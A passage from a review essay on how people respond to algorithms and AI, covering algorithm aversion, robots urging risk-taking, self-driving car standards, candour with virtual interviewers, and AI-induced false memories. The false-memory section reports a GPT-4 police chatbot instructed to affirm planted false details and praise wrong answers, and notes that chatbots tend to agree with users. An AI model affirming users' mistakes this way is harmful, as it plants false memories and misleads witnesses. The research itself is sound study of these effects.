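Some loss of confidence was justified because people's expectations were too high. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed 6. They expected to rank about 17 correctly themselves, but people actually managed about 2. The mistake was choosing the worse forecaster after seeing the results. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a possible reason, which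 researchers call the perfect automation schema. People expect a machine to be perfect, so they take any error as a sign that the whole system is inadequate, but they readily blame a person's error on the circumstances.

The hope of a perfect answer explains these results only in part. In every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked, people thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. In the larger airline study, people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be perfect still chose it less often if they had seen its forecasts (55%, compared with 63% of those who had not). In Dietvorst's later experiments with Bharti, by contrast, people chose themselves because they believed their own forecasts had a better chance of being perfect. People therefore seem to have at least two reasons for rejecting a better algorithm, and a designer who removes one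 may leave the other.

Greater accuracy may not remove either reason unless the algorithm becomes nearly perfect. Giving people some control over the forecasts can help because it also makes them more tolerant of errors, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.

### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite tendency. In its first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

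The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess)/(advice − first guess).

If someone first guesses 150 pounds, receives advice of 163, and then guesses 156.5, they have moved halfway to the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. In every task, including two that seem to call for human taste, people gave the same advice more weight when it was labeled "algorithm".

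| Task | Human source | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 275 other people | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how attractive someone will find a date | 48 other people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a man's weight | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgment and decision making, to predict the result of the dating task. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice. This suggests that they were more familiar with algorithm aversion than with the conditions under which it occurs.

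Whether people accept an algorithm depends partly on whether they have seen it make mistakes. Logg's participants had not, and neither had the comparison groups in the 2015 studies, which either preferred the model or were about equally divided. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. People trusted their own estimate more than a stranger's, although both would be based on the same information. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be overconfidence, which would make people reject a human adviser as well.

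Expertise can have a similar effect. When forecasting events such as whether Britain would begin the process of leaving the European Union by a given date, 70 professionals in American national security gave less weight to advice of any kind than 301 laypeople did. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the laypeople did better with advice from an algorithm because the experts largely ignored it. The groups also differed in age and sex, so expertise may not be the whole explanation.

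People's preferences also vary by subject. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

Even people who favour an algorithm may not rely on it enough. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, some people received an algorithm's figure and learned that it combined the guesses of 314 people, while others received one person's guess. The first group gave the advice more weight than the second, 0.34 compared with 0.24. But to be as accurate as possible, they should have adopted the algorithm's figure almost unchanged, since one more guess adds little to 314.

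Researchers also disagree about what counts as aversion. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some use the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably the best option, while others use it for any basic disapproval of algorithms. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe a "softer" form, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about who performs better. Only the narrow definition describes an error, since someone who distrusts a chatbot whose accuracy they don't know may just be careful.

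In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people also became less willing to use a language model after seeing it make mistakes. This was good judgment, because that model gave bad advice, unlike the one in the admissions task. Chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right, which favours algorithm appreciation. They may therefore accept too much advice, and then reject too much after one memorable mistake.

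### A robot that urges people on

The best-known test of the second question, whether a machine can change how much risk people take, is *The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021). Undergraduates played the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a computer game in which each pump of a virtual balloon adds to the possible winnings. The balloon can burst at any moment, and the player then loses the money for that balloon. One group played alone, another played beside a robot that was silent during the game, and the third played beside a robot that encouraged them with remarks such as "why did you stop pumping?"

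Hanoch and colleagues report that people with the encouraging robot took more risks, while the silent robot made no significant difference. According to a statement from the University of Southampton (2020), the encouraged group burst significantly more balloons than the others but also earned more money. Players in the control condition became more cautious after a balloon burst, but the encouraged players kept taking as much risk as before.

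More bursts and higher earnings can go together because most people stop too early. Suppose that a balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the hundredth, and that each pump is worth a penny. A player who plans to stop after *k* pumps then earns on average

*k*(1 − *k*/100) pence.

Stopping after 30 pumps earns an average of 21 pence per balloon. Stopping after 50 earns 25 pence, even though the share of balloons that burst rises from 30% to 50%, and stopping after 70 earns 21 pence. A robot that persuades someone to go from 30 pumps to 50 therefore corrects their risk aversion, but one that persuades them to go from 50 to 70 costs them money. The robot's encouragement apparently corrected risk aversion more than it cost people money. In a casino, the same encouragement would make people poorer on average, because the average bet loses money.

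The experiment does not show that the remarks had an effect because they came from a robot, since no participants received the same remarks from a person, a loudspeaker or a message on the screen. Peer pressure also makes people take more risks, so a human might have had a larger effect. Players may have guessed from the robot's question that the experimenters wanted them to pump more. In its summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that the participants were mostly women of the same age and risked only money.

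In a later study, *Robots to the rescue*, Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025) found that a robot could also reduce young adults' risk-taking by discouraging them. If robots can both increase and reduce risk-taking, their advice matters more than any general tendency to be bolder near a machine. The silent robot's lack of effect is further evidence for this.

In *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots*, 56 people played the balloon game once for comparison and then with a robot that suggested when to inflate the balloon and when to collect the money. The amount they inflated the balloons changed by about half a standard deviation, but practice could explain some of this because the game with the robot always came second. People who had customised their robot did not differ significantly from those who had not, so there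 is no sign that a personal stake in the robot made its suggestions more influential.

Robots do not always sway people. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* describes experiments on whether people will agree with a group of robots that unanimously gives a wrong answer. Brandstetter and colleagues found no conformity, while other researchers found it in both children and adults. These experiments used robots with bodies and short tasks with small stakes. A chatbot that discusses someone's savings over several months has more chances to persuade them, but it has no physical presence and might ask about debts or explain the odds. The balloon game can't show whether such a chatbot would lead people to take more or less risk with their investments.

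### How safe a self-driving car should be

Someone who rides in a self-driving car accepts both an algorithm and a risk. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes Dietvorst and Bharti as saying that most Americans would not feel comfortable in such a car, although research suggests that early adoption could save hundreds of thousands of lives. The two researchers expect resistance to continue even as algorithms improve, because no technology can remove all the uncertainty from driving.

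Their experiments support this only indirectly. People may not much mind whether a forecast misses by 10 or 12. But in driving, the difference between a scratched door and a dead pedestrian matters far more than the difference between a perfect trip and a scratched door. The square-root rule implies the opposite. Some people may still prefer to drive because they think they can react perfectly in an emergency, but that belief needs a separate test with drivers.

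The standard people judge an algorithm against may matter more. In another experiment by Dietvorst, described by Chicago Booth, people who learned that an algorithm did not usually meet their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. Demanding that self-driving cars never kill anyone is the same mistake if human drivers would kill more people.

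People also seem to hold machines to stricter standards. In the survey on credit scoring and recidivism, respondents would accept fewer errors from an algorithm than from human experts in at least some cases, such as overlooking suitable job applicants. Loss aversion could also make people stricter about self-driving cars, because a death caused by the car is a visible loss, while nobody can identify the people who would have died if a human had been driving. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments separates loss aversion from distrust of the technology.

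Still, people can reasonably want a self-driving car to be much safer than the average driver. Suppose average drivers have 10 serious crashes over a certain distance and self-driving cars have 8. If everyone switched, crashes would fall by a fifth. But the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or too fast. A careful driver who would have 5 crashes over that distance would face 60% more risk in the self-driving car. For this driver, switching makes sense only if the car is at least twice as safe as the average driver.

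Few people know their own crash risk, however, and many are likely to overrate themselves, as Logg's participants did when they trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's. The argument also can't justify a careful driver's objection to other people using self-driving cars, because that driver shares the road with drunk and tired people and would be safer if they switched.

Doubt about the evidence is another good reason to ask for a margin. A new self-driving car has covered few miles, its maker has an interest in reporting good results, and one software fault can affect thousands of cars on the same day. If the true crash rate might be 30% higher than the estimate, a car that seems 20% safer than a human driver could be slightly more dangerous, with 10.4 crashes (8 × 1.3) for every 10 by human drivers. This reason weakens as independent records accumulate.

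In a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, waiting ten years to replace all drivers with cars that are 20% safer would lead to 2,000 avoidable deaths, if deaths fell in the same proportion as crashes. But early accidents might turn the public against the technology for longer than the delay, and the 2015 experiments give some reason to fear this.

To separate bias from reasonable caution, researchers could give people equally good evidence about their own risk as drivers and the risk of a self-driving car, then ask how much safer the car would have to be before they accepted it. Any margin they still demanded could not come from doubt about the data or from overrating their own driving. It might come from loss aversion, or from a wish to stay in control and to have a person held responsible for a death, which many people would defend as a value.

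## Answering a machine honestly or favourably: social desirability bias

What people say about their drinking, their fears or the risks they would take depends partly on who is asking. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. For example, someone who drinks twelve glasses of wine a week may tell a doctor that it is six. People should be more honest with a chatbot than with a doctor if they don't care about looking good to a machine, but they should give both the flattering answer if they apply the same social rules to computers as to people.

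### How to catch a flattering answer

Measuring this bias means comparing people's answers with the truth, which researchers seldom know. They can sometimes check answers against records, for example by asking graduates whether they ever failed a course and then looking at the university's records. But many of the most sensitive facts, such as thoughts of suicide, leave no record.

Researchers can also ask people whether they agree with statements so flattering that they are true of almost no one. One such questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, includes "I never regret my decisions" and "I am a completely rational person". It separates impression management, which is aimed at other people, from self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering account. A high score suggests that someone tends to give flattering answers, but doesn't show which of their other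 answers are false.

A third method is to assign people to different interviewers at random. As Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018) explain in *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, each group should then contain about the same mix of heavy and light drinkers, so a difference in reported drinking must come from the interview. The method doesn't show which group told the truth. Researchers usually assume that the higher figure for an embarrassing habit is closer to the truth, but a student may also exaggerate their drinking to impress another student.

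### One virtual interviewer, with and without an audience

In 2014 Lucas, Gratch, King and Morency published the best-known experiment on whether people are more open with a machine. *It's Only a Computer*, a conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues from the same year, apparently covers the same experiment and describes the method. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist ads for a health interview with a virtual woman on a screen. She nodded, smiled and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that". She asked people where they came from, then about their sleep and other symptoms, and finally what they were most proud of.

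The experimenters told some participants that the interviewer ran on artificial intelligence. They told the others that she was like a puppet, controlled by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them and was choosing her questions. Each description was true for some of the participants who heard it and false for the rest, so the experimenters could separate the effect of believing that someone was listening from the effect of someone actually listening.

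The analysis covered 154 people, 77 with each description. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged (16.5 points against 18.6) and less impression management (56.3 against 59.8). The paper gives the first difference as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. The second difference was barely statistically significant. Whether a person was really operating the interviewer had no significant effect on either score.

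According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, the researchers also filmed participants' faces and found more intense expressions of sadness among those who thought no human was watching. An outside observer assessed the answers to sensitive questions, such as how close participants were to their families, and judged this group more willing to disclose personal information. These results are stronger evidence than the questionnaires because they don't depend on people's reports about themselves.

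Hatmaker, in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, concluded that people would rather confide in a virtual human than in a real one. The experiment did not test this, because everyone talked to the same virtual woman. The difference was whether participants believed a stranger was listening in the next room, and one complained that they would have said a lot more without the people listening in. The result is good evidence that an audience makes people guarded, but a questionnaire on a screen might have removed the audience just as well as a virtual human did.

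The researchers also dropped people who did not believe what they had been told about the interviewer. Clumsy automatic replies would make it easier to doubt that a person was in charge, so the remaining people in the two groups may have differed in more than the description they received.

Some participants were candid because they thought nobody was listening, when in fact a person was operating the interviewer. In a 1996 review of early research on computer questionnaires, Weisband and Kiesler wrote that such forms create "an illusion of privacy". Users of a commercial chatbot may have the same illusion if the company stores their conversations.

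Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, compared a virtual interviewer with the army's official health form and an anonymous version of that form. They recruited 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan, but technical failures reduced the sample to 24. The soldiers answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress in each format, and reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form.

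The official form goes into a soldier's record and may affect later postings and security clearances, which gives soldiers a reason to hold back. In earlier research by Warner and colleagues, soldiers who filled in the form anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official forms showed. Lucas and colleagues attribute the further increase in reported symptoms with the virtual interviewer to rapport, the feeling of getting on well with someone. But the interview always came after the anonymous form, so the soldiers had had more time to think about their symptoms, and its questions were worded slightly differently. In a second, larger sample, the difference between the interviewer and the anonymous form only approached statistical significance.

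### Good manners towards a computer

If people didn't care what a machine thought, they would have no reason to be polite to it. Reeves and Nass (1996) point out that if one of them rang to ask how you liked their book, you would probably say it was fine, but you might be less kind about it if someone else asked. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people treat computers the same way. In the first of two studies, 30 people worked with a computer and then evaluated it on the same machine, on an identical one or on paper. They rated it more favourably when it asked the questions itself.

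The paper questionnaire is an improvement on the 1994 politeness experiment, because nobody would expect the computer to learn what they wrote on paper. But the groups were again very small, and Heyselaar's larger repeat of the 1994 experiment found no politeness towards the computer.

Even if people are somewhat polite to computers, they may still be more careful with other people, and so lie more to them about things like drinking. The politeness studies can't settle this, because they compared computers only with other computers or paper. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared an interviewer labelled "human" with one labelled "computer", and found that people made more effort to defer to, engage or appease the "human". Shechtman and Horowitz had people type messages to a computer that gave scripted replies, and told some of them that they were talking to a person in the next room. Shechtman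 and Horowitz present their results as a challenge to the view that people treat computers and humans alike.

### Interviewers that make better conversation

If people are more guarded with humans than with machines, a more humanlike machine might make them more guarded. Schuetzler and colleagues tested this with American students, of whom 165 passed the attention checks. Some students answered questions from a 34-year-old man in professional clothes, some filled in an online survey, and the rest chatted with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots gave relevant replies during the opening small talk. For example, if a student mentioned swimming, the chatbot said that water sports were fun and asked how often they went. The other two gave the same generic reply to everyone. One chatbot of each kind had an animated face.

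| Interview | Drinks in a typical week | Days drunk in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Chatbot with relevant replies | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Chatbot with generic replies | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Online survey | 5.4 | 2.5 |

On a combined score for both questions, students reported less drinking to the man than to the chatbots, and less to the chatbots with relevant replies than to those with generic ones. On questions about exercise and eating vegetables, which students found less sensitive, the kind of interview made no significant difference. This suggests that students were hiding their drinking from the interviewer rather than just answering carelessly in some conditions.

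Schuetzler and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that converses better gets less honest answers, but the survey results make this less certain. Students reported about as many drunken days to the chatbot with relevant replies as in the survey, and the unusual figure is the 4.2 days they reported to the chatbot with generic replies. Perhaps talking to such an obviously stupid program made students franker than a survey does, or perhaps they didn't take it seriously. The groups were also small, with only about 50 students in the face-to-face and survey conditions combined.

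The chatbots as a whole did not differ significantly from the survey. Research on older technology shows a similar pattern. Weisband and Kiesler's 1996 review found that people disclosed more on computers than with traditional methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. Later meta-analyses found small differences or none between computer and paper questionnaires. Neither kind has an interviewer whom people would want to impress, so moving from paper to a screen doesn't remove that pressure.

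Adding a face to the chatbot had no detectable effect on how much drinking students reported. The face was a looping animation that did not react to anything, so this is only weak evidence against Gulati and Oliver's suggestion that a visible face would make users less willing to confide in a chatbot. Lind and colleagues, cited by Schuetzler's group, found that people gave more flattering answers about themselves to a survey with a face than to one with text alone. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a review of conversational interfaces, describes a study in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to a virtual figure or a human.

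*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, reports that Rhim and colleagues found people told a more conversational chatbot more about themselves, but also described themselves slightly more favourably. Someone can talk at length about their drinking and still understate how much they drink. *Beyond Words*, a later study of imagined conversations by Richardson and Schuetzler, found that relevant replies generally increased disclosure, except among people who were prone to describing themselves favourably or especially sensitive.

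The balance between honest and favourable answers may change as people get to know the interviewer. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which patients gave increasingly flattering answers to a virtual human over time, while those using a text-based system gave less flattering ones. Most of these experiments include only one session, so they would miss such a change.

### Showing an AI what it is thought to want

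Job applicants have reason to impress a machine that helps decide whether they are hired. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who believed that an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI values analysis above feeling.

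One of the studies included a group who described themselves without being assessed. On a seven-point scale of how analytically they approached tasks, they averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. If 5.42 is close to the truth, expecting an AI assessor distorted answers more than twice as much as expecting a human one. But 5.42 is only an approximation, since people describing themselves to researchers may also want to look good.

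In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight of their qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, to qualify for a real pool of research participants. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if they are all at the top, 26 if they are all at the bottom and 18 if the two kinds rank equally overall. The median total was 18 with a human assessor and 16 with an algorithm. The shift is small, but participants made it when their answers could affect whether they qualified for the pool.

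To see how the shift might affect selection, Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who accepts everyone scoring above 6 on the analytical scale. With this cut-off, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns. Some of these people might have crossed the cut-off even without the AI, because they answered twice, at least four days apart, and people's answers vary. An employer who instead hired the ten highest scorers would choose different people only if some participants adjusted their answers more than others did.

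People adjusted their answers less when they learned that an AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked people to consider why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, and it reversed when people had to write down why an algorithm might value emotion and intuition. This is strong evidence that beliefs about the assessor caused the shift. An applicant who holds such a belief is not necessarily irrational, since it may be true of a particular program, but the employer still gets a distorted picture of the applicant.

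### Language models that ask the questions

Companies now use language models to conduct job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an AI voice interviewer or a human recruiter. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that those hired performed well, and that applicants reported gender discrimination half as often after an AI interview. Applicants may have given the AI more useful information, but these results don't show whether they exaggerated less.

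In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) found that personality scores inferred by a chatbot were less prone to social desirability bias than scores from traditional tests, but did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. The study covered 159 people and did not randomly assign them.

Most of the recent evidence on surveys concerns comfort. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that most respondents felt at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human on topics such as personal finances and crime. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), 1,894 people rated how comfortable and willing they would be to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human. On average, they favoured the AI by 0.51 standard deviations. Those who chose to talk to the AI thought it much less judgmental than a human, while those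 who chose a human thought the two equally non-judgmental.

Interviews in *A Conditional Companion* (2026) suggest why people with mental health disorders may feel safer talking to a chatbot. Some turned to one when they felt ashamed or thought they were a burden to their friends. One hesitated to type something that felt stupid, then decided that it didn't matter because "it's just AI". But people who feel comfortable may still leave things out. A direct test would compare how many people admit the same behaviour to a language model and to a human, and check their answers against records where possible.

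### Audience, likeness and stakes

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants had different audiences. The soldiers and the participants in the 2014 experiment were more open when they thought that nobody who mattered would see their answers. When only an AI assessed Goergen's participants, they had no human audience either, but they wanted something that the AI could give or refuse. Not caring about a machine's opinion therefore makes people candid only when nothing they want depends on that opinion.

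The evidence that a humanlike manner matters is weaker. The students' reports of their drinking support it, but the animated face had no effect, and rapport may have made the soldiers more open. Perhaps a humanlike manner helps when people already feel safe and want to talk, but hurts when it reminds them that someone might judge them. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied manner, audience and stakes together.

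If it is right, people will answer the same chatbot differently in different settings. Someone at home asking it about a rash has good reason to mention an embarrassing detail. If an insurer runs the chatbot and uses the answers to set premiums, the same person has a reason to leave that detail out, however warm the chatbot sounds.

### Polite answers about robots

Social desirability bias also affects the evidence for the other biases, since much of that evidence consists of ratings. A student who has just spent an hour with a robot in its builders' laboratory may call it trustworthy to be kind to them. This is the ordinary politeness that Reeves and Nass describe, directed at the makers, and it doesn't require the student to feel polite towards the machine. A chatbot that asks users at the end of a conversation whether it was helpful is also asking in the way most likely to get a polite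 answer.

Comparing two groups doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose people's real trust in two robots is 4 and 5 on a scale of 1 to 7. If politeness adds one point to each rating, the difference between the robots is still one point. But if politeness moves each rating halfway to the top of the scale, the ratings become 5.5 and 6, and the difference shrinks to half a point. Politeness may also differ between the groups. People may be more reluctant to criticise a friendly chatbot than a curt one, which would look like a halo effect. They may also be more reluctant to criticise a robot that they have just put together with a researcher's help.

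Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting ratings anonymously, away from the machine, through someone who had no part in building it. They can also record whether people follow the machine's advice, though people may change their behaviour to please an experimenter too, as some players in the balloon game may have done. Paying people for good decisions helps, because they then earn less if they follow bad advice out of politeness.

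## Remembering what did not happen: false memories

People with false memories sincerely remember an event that never happened, or remember a real one inaccurately. Someone who gives a wrong answer about something they saw may therefore believe it, rather than be trying to look good or to please whoever is asking. A chatbot might cause false memories by asking a witness a leading question, or by misstating what was in an article the user has just read.

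### The event, the false detail and the memory test

*The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) traces this research to the early 1970s, when the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began to study witnesses. In experiments published in 1974, Loftus and a student, John Palmer, had people watch films of car accidents and estimate how fast the cars were going. People gave higher estimates when the question used the verb "smashed" instead of "hit". In the second experiment, those who got the "smashed" question were also more likely to say a week later that they had seen broken glass, although there was none.

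Most later experiments follow the same three steps. Participants see an event, such as a filmed robbery. They then encounter a false detail about it, perhaps in a question, a written account or a remark by another witness. Finally, they take a memory test on the original event. The change that the false detail causes in their memory is called the misinformation effect. In these experiments, people have remembered a stop sign as a yield sign and a green jacket as brown.

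People also make memory errors without any outside influence. *A court ruled case on therapy‐induced false memories* explains that after studying a list with words such as "tired", "bed", "dream" and "pillow", many people remember the word "sleep", which was not on it. A misinformation experiment therefore needs a control group that receives no false details.

The effect is well established when the false detail comes from another person. It tends to be stronger when the detail comes long after the event or is repeated. According to *Self-delivered misinformation*, it is also stronger when people trust the source, which is a reason to ask what happens when the source is a chatbot.

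### A police chatbot that confirmed wrong answers

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which Loftus co-authored, used the three steps to test AI interviewers. The 200 participants watched a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop, then played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes. A control group of 50 received no false details. The other 150 answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery, five of which assumed something false. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

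These participants answered the questions in one of three ways, with 50 people in each group:

- in an online survey;
- in a chat with a scripted "AI police chatbot", which asked the questions without commenting on the answers;
- in a chat with a generative "AI police chatbot", which used the language model GPT-4 to comment on the answers.

After another game of Pac-Man, everyone answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). The researchers counted an answer above 4 on any of the five false details as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the participants took the test again.

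| Condition | False memories at once | False memories after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the five details, not of people. Participants who talked to the generative chatbot had false memories of 1.82 of the five details on average, or 36.4%. Chan and colleagues write in one place that 36.4% of users were misled, but the average doesn't show how many people were. It would be the same if a little over a third of them believed all five false details or if most of them believed two.

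At first, people who had talked to the generative chatbot had about 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group. A week later the ratio was only 1.8, because the control group's false memories had nearly doubled. The first memory test may have caused part of that increase, since asking whether the robbers arrived by car suggests that they might have. After a week, the generative chatbot group still differed significantly from the control group, but no longer from the survey or scripted chatbot groups. The evidence that the chatbot did more lasting harm than a misleading survey is therefore weak.

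Unlike the survey and the scripted chatbot, the generative chatbot told people who accepted a false detail that their answer fitted the evidence, as the researchers had instructed it to do. When someone agreed that there had been a camera where the robbers left their car, the chatbot called the answer correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. It also contradicted people who were right to be doubtful. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported having seen one.

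The experiment is therefore a better test of affirmation than of chatbots in general. The scripted chatbot asked the same misleading questions without feedback, and its results did not differ significantly from the survey's. A police officer who praised wrong answers might create as many false memories as the generative chatbot did, but the experiment had no human interviewer. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research by Zaragoza and colleagues in which confirming feedback increased false memories in witness interviews. Ordinary chatbots tend to agree with their users, so one might confirm a witness's mistake without being instructed to, though it would not normally start with a list of false details to plant.

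Chan and colleagues also report that people were about twice as confident in their false memories after talking to the generative chatbot as in the control group (1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3). Part of this difference reflects the number of false memories rather than people's confidence in them. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1 for confidence, so the control group's average must include zeros for people with no false memories. A group with more such people would have a lower average even if everyone with a false memory was equally sure of it.

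### A robot's words and a chatbot's summary

*Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (Huang, Cheng and Rajaram, 2023) reports two experiments, with 120 people in total, in which a social robot occasionally misinformed participants about words before a test of which words they recognised. Participants took over 77% of the false words as memories. The researchers conclude that the robot was as powerful as humans at influencing others. If so, people's memories are open to suggestion in general, and a machine can exploit this without being more persuasive than a person.

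The words used with the robot were emotionally neutral and easy to confuse with one another, while people who have watched a robbery may remember clearly that nobody arrived by car. So the 77% doesn't mean that the robot was twice as harmful as the police chatbot.

The robot also warned participants that it was unsure of its information, but a single warning did not reduce false memories. Frequent warnings about specific words made people more cautious overall, but they still falsely remembered the words they had been warned about. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, by contrast, warnings about AI errors helped people classify tissue samples. Those participants could check the AI's answer against the sample, but someone who hears a doubtful word from a robot can't look at the original list again.

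Loftus and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis by Blank and Launay in which warnings given after the false information reduced its effect by nearly half on average. The warnings did nothing in some studies and removed the effect completely in others. Warnings about specific details worked much better than general ones. A notice at the bottom of the screen that a chatbot can make mistakes is a general warning, and it doesn't identify the statement users should forget.

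In everyday use, a chatbot is more likely to mix a few falsehoods into a mostly accurate conversation than to question someone about a robbery. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested how such falsehoods affect memory in 180 people. Each participant read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an honest or misleading summary, some discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that GPT-4o wrote the summaries and ran the chats. Finally, participants answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, including five about the false points.

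People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. Those who had read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control group, but Hedrih reports that this difference could have been due to chance. The comparison with the summary shows that the conversation had a larger effect than a plain text from the same model. But a conversation can return to the same false point several times, and repetition strengthens the misinformation effect, so the chatbot might have had less of an advantage over a summary that repeated its false points just as often.

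The misleading chatbot also made people less sure of what they remembered, and those with the most false memories were the least confident in their memories overall. This contrasts with Pataranutaporn's remark, quoted in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, that people "don't usually question their own memory". Perhaps these participants noticed that the chatbot's account did not quite match the article but couldn't tell which was right. Someone with the same doubt outside the experiment could look the point up, which participants could not do during the test.

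### Edited photographs and videos

AI can also alter the pictures people use to remember an event. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs, had them play Pac-Man, and then showed each person one of four versions of the set: the original photographs, the same set with 12 photographs edited by AI, short videos AI made from the originals, or short videos AI made from the edited set. The edits included making a woman smile and adding a military vehicle. Participants then answered questions about the original photographs.

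| Second set of pictures | False memories of the 12 photographs | Correct memories of the 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.27 | 7.94 |
| Videos made from the originals | 2.84 | 6.98 |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 | 6.47 |
| Videos made from edited photographs | 4.64 | 5.26 |

Both groups that saw edited material had significantly more false memories than the control group. Turning the edited photographs into videos significantly reduced correct memories, but the researchers report no significant difference in false memories between the photographs and the videos. The questions covered both added and removed items, so a general readiness to say "yes" can't explain the results. That readiness might have contributed to the results of the robbery experiment, because "no" was the right answer to all five questions about the false details.

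The control group saw the original photographs twice, which probably improved their memory of them. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from this extra practice. Researchers could measure how much by adding a group that sees no second set. Everyone also saw a label saying that the second set was AI-enhanced. People evidently formed false memories despite the label, but because everyone saw it, the experiment can't show whether it made false memories less common.

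The MIT Media Lab, where the experiments with the police chatbot, the articles and the photographs originated, concludes that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory. None of the three experiments compared an AI with a human interviewer, writer or picture editor, so they don't show that the capacity is unprecedented. Doctored photographs strongly affected memory before generative AI existed. In a 2002 study by Wade and colleagues, about half of the participants came to remember a childhood balloon ride that had never happened, after seeing a faked picture of themselves in the balloon. AI has clearly made photographs easier to alter. Anyone with a phone can now make such a picture in seconds, and some cameras alter photographs automatically.

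### Whether the tests measure memory

A participant might say that the robbers came by car for any of three reasons. The police chatbot's false detail may have changed what they remember. They may have filled a gap with what the chatbot told them because they never noticed how the robbers arrived. Or they may remember the robbers walking up to the shop but defer to the chatbot because it appears to know better. The memory test counts all three as false memories, although the third is compliance.

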